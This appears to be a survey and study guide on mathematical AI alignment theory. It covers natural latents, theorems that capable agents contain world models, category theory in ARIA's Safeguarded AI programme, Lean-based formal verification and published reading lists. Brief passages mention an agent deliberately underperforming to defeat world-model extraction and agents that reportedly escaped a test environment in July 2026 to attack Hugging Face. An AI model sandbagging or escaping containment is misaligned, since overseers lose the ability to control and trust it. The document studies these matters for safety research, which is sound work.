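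*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) gives a related theorem for language models. If a text almost completely determines the concepts behind it, and the possible next words are varied enough, the model's activations are a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of those concepts. The first condition resembles redundancy and would fail for ambiguous text.

Kirchner tested condensation's measure on features from small networks, comparing sparse autoencoders with principal component analysis (which finds the directions of greatest variation) and with random directions. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the autoencoder achieved 86% of the possible reduction in this measure. It also did best on the opening words of children's stories, including with GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. But principal component analysis did best when the shared concept was which of 50 words had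 come first, because the autoencoder used its features to represent individual words.

On random passages from the web, no method saved more than about 0.1 bits compared with storing each token separately. The test could have missed shared concepts in ordinary text, because Kirchner treated positions in the passage as the parts, and a random passage has little structure tied to position. He also didn't test the theory's main claim, that two good sets of features contain the same concepts.

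Eisenstat has doubts about the conditions too. In *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026), he asks for less artificial examples than his own, which involve sums of dice rolls. He suspects that the colours at different points of a visual scene won't meet his strong conditions. One difficulty is that concepts of similar size interfere with each other. A viewer should be able to recover a tree's overall shape from a sample of points that misses one branch, but can't if that branch is a large part of the tree.

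### Must a capable agent have a world model?

Translation is possible only if the AI has a model to translate. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't require one, because an agent can react directly to the world. A selection theorem shows that any agent performing well enough in a class of environments must have a certain internal structure. An early attempt at such a theorem, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970, is often quoted as proving that every good controller contains a model of what it controls. But its definition of a model is so weak that a controller which always does the same thing can count as having one.

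Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a stronger result about agents that adapt to changes in their environment. To see the idea, suppose an agent scores a point for correctly judging whether a patient has a disease, without examining the patient. An experimenter exposes the patient to a possible cause, then removes the disease with probability $\alpha$, and tells the agent all this. At $\alpha = 0$ the agent answers "disease". As $\alpha$ rises, it switches to "no disease" at $\alpha = 3/8$. If the agent is optimal, the two answers must be equally likely to be right at that point. So if exposure causes the disease with probability $p$,

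$$\left(1 - \tfrac38\right)p = \tfrac12,$$

and $p = 0.8$. The agent's choices have revealed a causal probability.

The general theorem covers agents that respond well to every local intervention and to random mixtures of them. A local intervention replaces a variable's value with a function of that value. An optimal agent's choices determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect its utility, except in finely tuned cases. If the agent's regret is at most a small $\delta$, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to $\delta$, and the model may omit weak causal links. In simulations with two hidden variables, the recovered models were more accurate when regret was lower.

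These are strong assumptions. The experimenter must know the agent's utility function, and the agent's decision can't affect the environment, which excludes most problems with a sequence of actions. Richens and Everitt expect they could remove the second assumption.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) addresses sequences of actions directly. Suppose a push opens a sticky door with unknown probability. The agent can meet its goal in two ways: press a left button and then open the door in at most $k$ of 100 pushes, or press a right button and then open it in more than $k$. A capable agent presses the button for the likelier alternative. If it presses right for every $k$ up to 69 and left from 70 on, the probability that a push opens the door is about 0.7.

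In their theorem, the agent can achieve any goal made of up to $n$ steps at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. Its choices then determine every transition probability $P$ of the environment with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error bound is about 0.1 for goals of 51 steps and 0.01 for goals of 5,001. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one has an error of at most 0.03 at 5,001 steps. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs no model, since it can choose well without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

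They tested this in a random environment with 20 states. The agents failed some goals completely, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$.

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state and that every state is reachable from every other. The second assumption rules out irreversible events, including permanent shutdown. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random, provided $\delta$ is below 1/2, and to agents that see only part of the state.

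*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the worst-case requirement with low average regret. It treats each test as a bet. If one answer is right 90% of the time, an agent that loses 5% of the best possible score can choose the other answer at most about 6% of the time. But if the better answer is right only 51% of the time, an agent can always choose the worse one and lose only about 4%. An agent that performs well must therefore track distinctions that make a substantial difference to its score, but it can ignore the rest.

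When an agent observes only part of its environment, different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations, so its behaviour may not reveal the true one. Nayebi shows that the agent's memory must still separate histories that call for different confident predictions. He also proves that if two agents have almost no regret on the same tests and make no unnecessary distinctions, their distinctions must match, up to relabelling. This directly answers the question of shared concepts, but only for concepts that the tests require.

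### What "contains a model" means

The recovery theorems all show that someone could calculate a model from the agent's choices. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't show that the agent stores the model in a recognisable form or uses it to plan. The calculation also starts from a list of states or variables that the experimenter supplies, so it can't reveal concepts that people lack.

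Richens and colleagues hope that overseers could extract a capable agent's world model and use it to check whether the agent's plans are safe. Extracting the model would require asking the agent to pursue a great many goals, and an agent that deliberately did badly on some of them would violate the theorem's assumptions. The result is therefore more useful as a reason to expect capable agents to have world models than as a way to extract them.

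### What to study

To study natural latents, a reader needs conditional probability and the first few chapters of an information theory textbook, up to the chain rule for entropy and conditional mutual information. Wentworth and Lorell prove the approximate theorem with diagrams and explain the diagram rules in an appendix. They also set a good exercise, which is to reduce the 0.12 bits in the coin example to 0.058 by tracking the two redundancy errors separately. Eisenstat's paper uses similar tools but has about 40 pages of dense notation. His open problems also include models from statistical physics, such as random walks and magnets near a critical temperature.

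Understanding the 2025 world-model theorem mainly requires Markov chains and the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each number of successes in $n$ tries. The 2024 theorem requires causal Bayesian networks, and Nayebi's results on partial observation require partially observable MDPs.

Levine's problem MAIS-02 suits a statistician. The 2024 proof assumes the experimenter can learn the agent's policy exactly, and the problem is to find how many experiments are enough when each one reveals only one sampled action. Levine suggests starting with two-variable diagrams, where a computer can find every causal model consistent with the agent's behaviour. Someone who prefers experiments could run the test Kirchner did not run, by training two autoencoders from different starting points and checking whether their best-scoring concepts match.

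## Is category theory useful for alignment theory?

The theorems about world models treat a model as a single object, with one list of states and one table of probabilities. Nobody could model a power grid that way, because different teams would model different parts, probably using different mathematics, and then combine their models. Category theory is the general mathematics of how things combine, and its supporters hope it will let people trust a combined model after checking its parts.

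### Categories and functors

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. An arrow $f$ from $A$ to $B$ and an arrow $g$ from $B$ to $C$ compose to give an arrow $g \circ f$ from $A$ to $C$. Grouping the arrows in a longer chain differently doesn't affect the result, and every object has an identity arrow that leaves any arrow composed with it unchanged. For example, sets and the functions between them form a category.

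A functor maps one category to another and preserves identities and composition:

$$F(g \circ f) = F(g) \circ F(f).$$

The chain rule has this form because, at a given input, the derivative matrix of two network layers in sequence is the product of the two layers' derivative matrices. Backpropagation uses this to compute gradients one layer at a time.

### Wiring machines together

Spivak (2015), in *The steady states of coupled dynamical systems compose according to matrix arithmetic*, studies open systems, which receive inputs and produce outputs. The simplest kind is a machine with a set of states. Its current state determines its output, and its current state and input together determine its next state.

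Here the objects of the category are interfaces, which specify a machine's input and output ports. The arrows are wiring diagrams, which show how to join smaller boxes into a larger one. A functor sends each interface to the set of machines that fit it, and each diagram to the operation that joins machines as the diagram shows. Because the functor preserves composition, engineers get the same machine whether they wire the parts into subsystems first or connect everything at once.

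A steady state is one that a machine stays in while its input is constant. Spivak counts these in a matrix with a row for each input and a column for each output. In his example, the first machine takes T or F as input and shows red, blue or green. The second takes a colour as input and outputs "up" or "down". When the first machine feeds the second, their matrices multiply:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&2&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\4&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

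With input F, the first machine has two steady states, both showing blue. Given blue, the second also has two, both with output "up". Any of the first pair can go with any of the second, which makes four. The general proof is the same: the combined machine is steady exactly when the first machine is steady under the outside input and the second is steady under the first one's output. (Spivak's comment on the example misreads the product and has four of the five steady states output "down". All five output "up".)

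Parallel wiring and feedback have similar rules. The steady-state matrix can be much smaller than the full table. In Spivak's example, which has six machines with three states each and four two-valued inputs in total, the full table has 11,664 rows, while the steady-state matrix is 16 by 16.

The matrix leaves out everything except steady states. Suppose a machine outputs its state, and its next state is the opposite of its input. Its matrix is

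$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the machine's output feeds back into its input, the number of steady states is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, which is 0. That count is correct, but the matrix doesn't show that the machine alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Libkind and Myers (2025), in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, acknowledge that the behaviour of the parts doesn't always determine all the behaviour of the whole. They suggest deriving what one can from the parts and studying the difference.

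### Combining safety certificates

Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, apply the same approach to safety. They start from an older method of Amir Pnueli's, in which each component has a set of safe states, an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. A component is certified if two conditions hold:

- From a safe state, any input that meets the assumption leads to another safe state.
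- In every safe state, the output meets the guarantee.

Suppose a large tank drains a tenth of its water each hour into a small tank, which pumps everything it holds back an hour later. The large tank is safe up to 100 litres. If it starts an hour safe and at most 10 litres flow in, it stays safe, because $0.9 \times 100 + 10 = 100$, and at most 10 litres flow out. The small tank is safe up to 10 litres. If at most 10 litres flow in, it stays safe and pumps at most 10 litres back. Each tank's guarantee is the other's assumption. This isn't circular, because each hour's guarantees support the next hour's assumptions, so if both tanks start safe, they remain safe.

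Capucci and Myers noticed that a certified machine is an ordinary machine in a different category. Its objects are sets with some elements marked as acceptable, and its arrows are functions that send acceptable elements to acceptable elements. The rule for combining certificates follows from the rule for combining arrows.

Researchers had already studied this method for simple machines. The categorical version also covers machines that behave randomly and systems of differential equations. For differential equations, it gives a new rule for combining Lyapunov functions, which are energy-like quantities that certify stability. A second rule transfers a certificate from a simplified model to a more detailed one if the simplification respects the dynamics. Capucci and Myers leave practical software to future work. For an AI system, someone would also have to find suitable safe states, assumptions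 and guarantees, which may be the hardest part.

### What ARIA's projects have produced

Capucci and Myers had funding from the Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder with a £59 million programme on mathematical guarantees for AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, many in category theory. The list also includes Kosoy's learning theory. Together the projects are meant to produce a "dissertation-length definition" of languages for writing world models, specifications and proof certificates.

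In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, its director, Ammann, argues that building in any one modelling language would limit what people could verify, because real systems mix software, physics and chance. She describes "categorical and diagrammatic foundations" as a bet on a common framework for modelling such systems. Her example of success is Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, which became the basis of SQL databases.

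As of May 2026, the programme, which ends in late 2027, had not yet produced the reference definition. The projects had produced pieces of the theory, including Capucci and Myers's result and Libkind and Myers's general framework for open systems. In *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, Baez (2025) also reports that the Topos Institute, whose work in Britain ARIA largely funds, demonstrated its category-based modelling software, CatColab, at a programme meeting.

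A related result concerns the sets of probability distributions used in infra-Bayesianism. For example, a bet could pay 1 if a fair coin and a coin about which nothing is known land differently. If the unknown coin lands first, the expected payoff is 1/2 whatever the result. If the fair coin lands first, the usual model allows the unknown coin to always match it, so the worst-case payoff is 0. But if neither coin affects the other, the order shouldn't matter.

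In *Compositional imprecise probability*, Liell-Cock and Staton (2024) trace such problems to the standard model's failure to support every kind of composition. They fix this by naming each unknown choice, so that the model can track which outcomes depend on it, and they prove that this gives tighter bounds on the uncertainty. Sam Staton now leads one of ARIA's projects.

### Agents as matrices

Cartesian frames come from agent foundations. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a frame as a set of options for an agent, a set of possible environments, and an outcome for each combination. In a reduced version of their example, a driver chooses between a seaside road and a highway, and the numbers show how much she likes each outcome:

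| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Seaside** | 1 | 7 |
| **Highway** | 5 | 5 |

Suppose she discovers a country road worth 6 in any weather, and call the larger frame $D$ and the original $C$. A morphism, which is an arrow between frames, consists of two functions. One, $g$, sends each option in $C$ to an option in $D$. The other, $h$, goes backwards, from environments in $D$ to environments in $C$. For every option $a$ in $C$ and environment $f$ in $D$, the outcomes must match:

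$$a \cdot h(f) = g(a) \star f,$$

where $\cdot$ and $\star$ look up outcomes in $C$ and $D$.

Here $g$ sends each road to itself and $h$ sends each kind of weather to itself. The morphism means that the driver in $D$ can do anything the driver in $C$ can. There is no morphism from $D$ to $C$, because no option in $C$ gives a 6. There is also a morphism from $C$ to a frame where it never rains, since $h$ doesn't have to map to every environment in $C$. An agent can therefore be in a stronger position because it has more options or because its environment can do less.

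Some functors change the level of detail. Suppose we care only whether she is late, which happens only if she takes the seaside road in the rain. A functor that replaces each number with "late" or "on time" makes the country road identical to the highway. There is now a morphism from $D$ to $C$, so the country road gives her no extra control over whether she arrives on time.

Garrabrant and colleagues use frames mainly to define subagents. One kind of subagent is an agent that commits to fewer options, and another is a member of a team. They prove that every subagent in their general sense combines the two. The larger agent first commits to some of its options, and the subagent is then one member of the team that chooses among them. The framework has no probabilities yet, so it can't express the claim that an agent maximises expected utility, and it doesn't predict what an agent will choose.

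### Neural networks

In a position paper, Bruno Gavranović, Paul Lessard and colleagues present category theory as an algebraic theory of all neural network architectures. A typical constraint on an architecture is that two sequences of operations must give the same result. For example, shifting an image and then applying a layer should give the same output as applying the layer and then shifting the result. Category theorists write this as a diagram whose paths agree, and the same kind of diagram can express constraints that, unlike this one, don't come from symmetry.

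*Category Theorists in AI* (Baez, 2025) reports that the idea of applying category theory to AI helped a start-up called Symbolica raise \$30 million and hire category theorists. The company's founder, George Morgan, was "never fully sold on category theory" and later fired some of them.

*Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) extends the approach from networks to whole agents. It treats an architecture as a specification of parts and wiring, and an agent as a functor that realises it. This could help people compare designs, though such comparisons would not by themselves be results about safety.

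### What did category theory add?

Supporters value category theory as a common language. Baez suggests that software based on very general mathematics is more flexible and easier to verify. Ideas can also move between fields. Mathematics that Baez developed and now uses to model epidemics helped inspire the framework that Myers brought to ARIA. Baez has stayed out of the programme and describes "profoundly mixed emotions" about it, partly because such general tools could also serve harmful purposes. In a comment on Baez's post, Capucci says that much of the work combines existing methods and that the new part is mostly "doing all of it at once".

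One of the sharper criticisms comes from Joseph Hirsh, a category theorist, in *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary*, his account of a 2021 summit between his field and AI safety researchers. When someone from AI safety proposed controlling AI, a typical reply from the category theorists was to ask whether a thermostat controls a room's temperature or the temperature controls the thermostat. Hirsh shared their philosophical views, but in most conversations he didn't hear them move from questioning concepts to offering tools.

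Getting started with category theory also takes a lot of study. Libkind and Myers's central object is a "symmetric monoidal loose right module". Spivak kept category theory out of much of his paper so that engineers could read it. Garrabrant and colleagues likewise put the categorical details in an appendix, and they leave open how much a fully categorical treatment would simplify their proofs.

The following table compares each use with what people could do without category theory:

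| Use | Without category theory | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Steady states | A short proof for machines in series | One theorem for every wiring diagram |
| Safety certificates | Rules for simple machines | One rule for several kinds of system, and a new rule for Lyapunov functions |
| Sets of probabilities | The coin problem, visible by hand | A general diagnosis and a model that fixes it |
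| Cartesian frames | Frames, morphisms and both kinds of subagent | One definition that covers both kinds |
| Neural networks | The chain rule and symmetry constraints | A common description of many architectures |

The main benefit is generality, which matters most to people building software for many kinds of model, as ARIA is, and less to someone checking one kind of system. For instance, *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* divides the verification of a large network into smaller problems, and its abstract describes the method without category theory. The results on certificates and imprecise probability are the best evidence that the general approach can also lead to new theorems. None of the five yet helps predict what goals a trained AI system will have.

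### How much to learn

Most of the alignment theory covered so far requires no category theory, though that could change. In *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View*, the pseudonymous user Moby-Dick (2026) asked who was applying category theory to alignment. Jonty Male replied that agent foundations increasingly uses category-theoretic tools, including in work on natural latents and infra-Bayesianism. But readers can follow the main theorem on natural latents and the regret bounds for robust bandits without them.

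Understanding Cartesian frames requires only sets, functions and the definitions given here. Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* goes further, recommending four parts of Saunders Mac Lane's graduate textbook that cover basic definitions, limits, adjoints and monads, but it lists Cartesian frames only as bonus reading. Contributing to projects like ARIA's requires a serious course in category theory, followed by monoidal and double categories. Ammann's thesis lists a gentler starting point, Brendan Fong and David Spivak's *An Invitation to Applied Category Theory*.

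Before committing to any of this, a programmer can test their interest by writing two small machines, multiplying their steady-state matrices, and checking the answer against a list of every combined state. A harder exercise is to design a matrix that also detects the machine that alternates between 0 and 1. The matrix can do this if each row and column stands for two successive signals instead of one.

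## What must one know to prove safety properties with a computer?

Safety certificates for two water tanks are short enough to check by hand. Proofs about real software can run to millions of lines, so researchers write them in a language that a computer can check. A proof assistant is a program that checks such proofs and helps people write them.

### Proofs as programs

Mathematicians have adopted Lean more widely than any other proof assistant, according to Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 3, for example, has the type `Nat`, for natural number. A proposition is also a type, and its proofs are the expressions of that type. A proof of "p and q" is a pair made of a proof of p and a proof of q. A proof of "if p, then q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. The function `fun ⟨hp, hq⟩ => ⟨hq, hp⟩`,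 an example from *Lean (proof assistant)*, swaps the two halves of a pair, so it proves that "p and q" implies "q and p". To check the proof, Lean only has to check the function's type, much as an ordinary compiler does when it rejects code that adds a number to a word.

Now consider an infusion pump that must never give a patient more than 100 mg of a drug. It refuses any request that would take the total over the limit:

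```lean
def step (given request : Nat) : Nat :=
  if given + request ≤ 100 then given + request else given

def totalAt (request : Nat → Nat) : Nat → Nat
  | 0     => 0
  | t + 1 => step (totalAt request t) (request t)

theorem never_over (request : Nat → Nat) (t : Nat) :
    totalAt request t ≤ 100 := by
  induction t with
  | zero => simp [totalAt]
  | succ t ih =>
    simp only [totalAt, step]
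    split
    · assumption
    · exact ih
```

`step` is the controller, and `totalAt` gives the total after `t` requests. The theorem covers every sequence of requests and every `t`. Its proof is by induction. The total starts at 0, which is within the limit. If the total is within the limit after `t` requests (the hypothesis `ih`), it is also within the limit after the next one. Either the pump gives the dose after testing that the new total is at most 100, or it withholds the dose and the total stays the same. If a programmer removes the test, the proof no longer compiles.

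The lines after `by` are instructions for building a proof. Nobody has to trust the instructions or whoever wrote them, because a small program called the kernel checks the finished proof. Other programs can also check it independently, as Lean's creator explains in a talk (de Moura (2026), in *Lean*). This helps because kernels can have bugs, and Lean's developers published a post-mortem of a kernel bug in August 2026.

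The kernel can't tell whether the theorem says what people want. A pump that refuses every request also satisfies `never_over`.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Proof appeals to safety researchers because testing can't show that something never happens. In *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, Kang and Kim (2026) point out that one working attack proves a program is vulnerable, but "no attack works" is a claim about every possible input. They prove that a better AI attacker doesn't remove this limit, since for programs in general, any attacker that stops after a computable number of attempts misses infinitely many vulnerable programs. Their example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested the environment, but the agents chained together vulnerabilities that nobody had known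 about.

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out the guaranteed-safe approach to AI in 2024. It combines a world model, which describes how actions affect the world, with a specification of which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that, according to the world model, the AI's actions meet the specification. For the pump, the world model might describe how the body absorbs and clears the drug. The specification might require the drug's concentration in the blood to stay below a toxic level with at least 99.9999% probability. A powerful AI could propose doses, and a simpler program called a gatekeeper would allow only those with a valid proof.

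ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme grew out of this idea. Its founding case, *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023), noted that fewer than 0.4% of papers at top AI conferences mentioned proof or similar formal methods. Dalrymple proposed world models that would cover the physical and social conditions for human flourishing. Under Nora Ammann, the programme's theory projects aim more modestly to give other people languages for writing such models.

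Replying to Kumar (2025) in *contributing to an open problems list*, Quinn Dougherty suggested that researchers start even smaller, by building gatekeepers for toy problems. This would let them study how people state specifications and give them something concrete to try to break.

### Proofs about neural networks

The simplest robustness certificates track ranges of values. Suppose a unit computes $\max(0, 2x-y)$, and small changes to the network's input can put $x$ anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1 and $y$ anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The unit's output must then lie between 1.2 and 1.8. A program computes such ranges layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the right answer is above the highest possible score for every other answer, no allowed change can alter the result.

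The ranges quickly become too wide, because this method doesn't track how values depend on each other. If two units both output $x$, and $x$ has a range of width 0.2, their difference is always 0, but subtracting the ranges gives −0.2 to 0.2. More precise methods split the problem into cases, which takes longer. Dalrymple reported in 2023 that formal methods had been applied to some systems with more than 100 million parameters.

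Randomised smoothing works on large image classifiers. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. If the majority is big enough, a small change to the image can't overturn it. This guarantee has a small chance of being wrong because it relies on sampling. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and in 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71%. The permitted change, spread evenly over a typical image, was only about a third of one brightness level out of 256. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, calls such threat models narrow and artificial, since real images change because of rain, fog or deliberate alterations to the scene.

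A different kind of proof concerns a network's accuracy over all its inputs. In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues studied 151 one-layer transformers trained to pick the largest number in a short list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 16.8 million possible lists. A computer can try them all, and the networks were right more than 99% of the time. This becomes impossible for longer lists, so the researchers looked for shorter proofs based on how the networks work, which is mostly by attending to the largest number and copying it. The best of these proofs guaranteed an accuracy above 90%, but the one that needed the least computation guaranteed less than 50%. The researchers' explanation of the network left out many small errors, which mostly cancel in practice but which a worst-case proof has to add up.

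These networks are millions of times smaller than a modern language model. Better tools may help a little. TorchLean, released in May 2026 according to a timeline from Lean, connects Lean to PyTorch, the software many developers use to build networks.

### The proof covers only the model

Suppose the real pump stores its total in 8 bits, which count up to 255 and then start again from 0. A patient has had 90 mg, and a nurse requests 170 mg by mistake. The sum, 260, becomes 4, so the pump gives the dose and records a total of 4. The recorded total still never exceeds 100, but the patient has received 260 mg.

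The main objection to guaranteed-safe AI is that a proof that starts from an estimate about a real system can't be more certain than that estimate. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that models of real systems can only estimate, for example, how likely a drone is to crash. Engineers usually base such estimates on past results, which may not exist for a new and powerful AI.

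Specifications are also a problem. A dose limit of 100 mg could be too high for a child. Participants in the *Science of Safe AI* workshop had no single definition of safety, but agreed that harm depends on context. A robot that spills water is less dangerous in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance. Formal languages can't yet express many such requirements, and it is even less clear how to specify that an AI must not manipulate people.

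Steve Omohundro, who supports the approach, has the narrower aim of protecting infrastructure by proving that a specified class of attackers can't break specified rules, such as keeping cryptographic keys secret. Engineers can also design systems to be easy to verify, so the limits on verifying arbitrary programs matter less. This is a good reply for software, where the model can be almost exact. But Omohundro also wants social mechanisms that resist manipulation, and that requires a model of people.

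Critics also objected to the cost of formal verification. In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one supporter cited experts who correctly expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026, and predicted that this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications.

### Proofs have become cheap

In 2025, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that an AI coding agent could complete many complex proof steps but needed an expert as its "project manager". By March 2026, according to de Moura, a general-purpose AI had translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved the Lean version correct. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how AI agents formalised the theorem in just under two weeks later that year.

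Software has seen similar progress. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A program first turned the libraries' existing random-input tests into specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 MB would make the code fail. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, and the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

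### Is specification now the scarce skill?

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, and about 45% came with Lean code. But Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, warns that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorem in these cases, but readers could easily assume it did.

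Mistakes in a statement can be hard to spot. The same post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which $a^n + b^n \ne c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ and every $n \ge 3$. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

Lean also doesn't check the written argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the proof in the paper. The result itself is in little doubt, according to Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, who nevertheless call the written proof mostly incomprehensible.

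The evidence from software is stronger. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier method in which an AI writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On one set of coding problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no requirement on the program's result, and only 1.9% had a requirement that referred to a separate specification. The example in the original prompt had no such requirement either, so they blame the way people report verification rates, not the method. In their own system, every verified program had to meet a requirement that referred to a specification, but 11% to 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests.

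There is some evidence on the other side. Claude didn't need an expert to specify each of the 123 libraries, because "never crashes" is a standard requirement and the tests already existed. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Lean's main library. A proof can also be evidence that its statement is right, even if nobody has checked the statement. In 2026 the company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The Lean statement of this theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena considers the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a mistake would probably have made the statement false and so impossible to prove.

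This last kind of evidence is much weaker for safety, where a mistaken specification is often easier to prove than a correct one, as with the pump that refuses everything. Specifying and auditing therefore seem to be the scarce skills wherever no trusted specification exists, as is usual for AI systems. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, reach a similar conclusion, though they work for a firm that sells verification.

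An auditor has to list what a proof assumes as well as what it proves. The Ethereum Foundation did this for SP1, software that produces proofs that other programs ran correctly. The assumptions included the correctness of Lean's kernel, a translation of the processor's official specification, and several parts of SP1. In Lean, the command `#print axioms never_over` lists the axioms the pump theorem depends on and would reveal an unfinished proof, but it can't reveal a bad definition.

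Researchers can practise on results about AI safety. The AI Safety Formalization Atlas, maintained by Mario Brčić, collects Lean proofs of such results and verdicts on submitted solutions to the MAIS problems, as Levine explains. (Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* is also called a formalization atlas, but covers mathematics and computer science in general.) An AI checking one of Levine's problems found a gap in Critch's published proof of his bounded version of Löb's theorem. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis, and a version of the theorem now has a Lean proof.

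### Who needs which skills

Lean is a functional programming language, in which programs consist mainly of functions and use recursion instead of loops. Anyone who wants to read or write Lean should learn this style first. To audit definitions, they also need the basics of dependent type theory, in which types can depend on values, as `totalAt request t ≤ 100` depends on `t`. Only people who build proof assistants or study their foundations need the full theory.

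Temporal logic describes behaviour over time. In this setting $\Box$ means "always" and $\Diamond$ means "eventually", so

$$\Box(\text{stop pressed} \to \Diamond\,\text{pump off})$$

says that whenever someone presses stop, the pump eventually turns off. "Eventually" could mean next year, so a real specification would need a deadline. Engineers who specify controllers, robots or systems of AI agents need this logic most.

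They should also learn model checking, in which a program explores every state a system can reach. With 101 possible totals and 256 possible requests, the 8-bit pump has only 25,856 cases to check. Ten such pumps together have about $10^{20}$ combinations of totals, so larger systems require abstraction or proof. *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* (Fedorin, 2026) also lists separation logic as a useful tool. Separation logic describes which parts of memory a piece of code may use, so it matters mainly to people who verify low-level software.

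People who want to certify neural networks depend more on linear algebra and optimisation, and can start without type theory. For everyone else, the pump is a reasonable first exercise. A beginner could write a theorem ruling out the pump that refuses everything, then model the 8-bit version with a separate record of the drug actually given, and check which theorems still hold.

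## What do the published study guides recommend, and where do they disagree?

Few people have time to learn all the mathematics that these lines of work use. Several researchers have published guides on where to start, but the guides disagree on basic matters, such as whether to take a course in analysis, the rigorous theory behind calculus.

### Four guides

The oldest guide still in use is Soares's *A Guide to MIRI's Research* (2015), written for students who hope to work at MIRI, where much of agent foundations began. He starts with set theory, computability, logic and probability, then gives reading lists on six problems, including decision theory, reasoning about more intelligent successors, and corrigibility. He lists linear algebra, topology and category theory last, as optional tools. He advises readers to learn the basics, then choose one problem and study it in depth, and to skip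 whatever they already know.

Wentworth's *Study Guide* (2021) is for people who want to work on technical problems that nobody yet understands, especially agency and alignment. It covers more than 20 subjects, including differential equations, economics, biology and control theory. He learned most of this over five or six years, starting in high school, and he stresses that nobody needs all of it.

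Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* (2023) is narrower. It lists selected chapters from textbooks on complexity theory, functional analysis, probability and bandits, followed by research papers on regret in reinforcement learning. She uses it with the people she mentors at MATS, a research training programme, and says she keeps it more or less current. Her *Video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda* (2024) accompany the list.

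The newest guide is the course material for the Iliad Intensive. About 20 people helped write the April 2026 version, which has 19 modules, each designed for one day, with lecture notes, coding problems, and mathematical exercises with solutions. The topics include singular learning theory, interpretability, natural latents, Löb's theorem and debate. The listed prerequisites are deep learning, linear algebra, calculus, probability and statistics, information theory and some theoretical computer science. The organisers also describe mathematical maturity as very valuable.

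| Guide | Date | Intended reader | Main fields | Expected depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 2015, lightly updated to 2022 | Future MIRI researchers | Set theory, logic, computability, probability | The basics, then one problem in depth |
| *Study Guide* | 2021 | People working on poorly understood problems | Linear algebra, differential equations, optimisation, probability, economics | A first or second exposure to many subjects |
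| *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* | 2023, still maintained | Contributors to Kosoy's agenda | Complexity, functional analysis, probability, bandits | Graduate level, in selected chapters |
| Iliad Intensive | 2026 | People with strong mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science | Learning theory, interpretability, agency, oversight | One day per topic |

### Courses with a teacher

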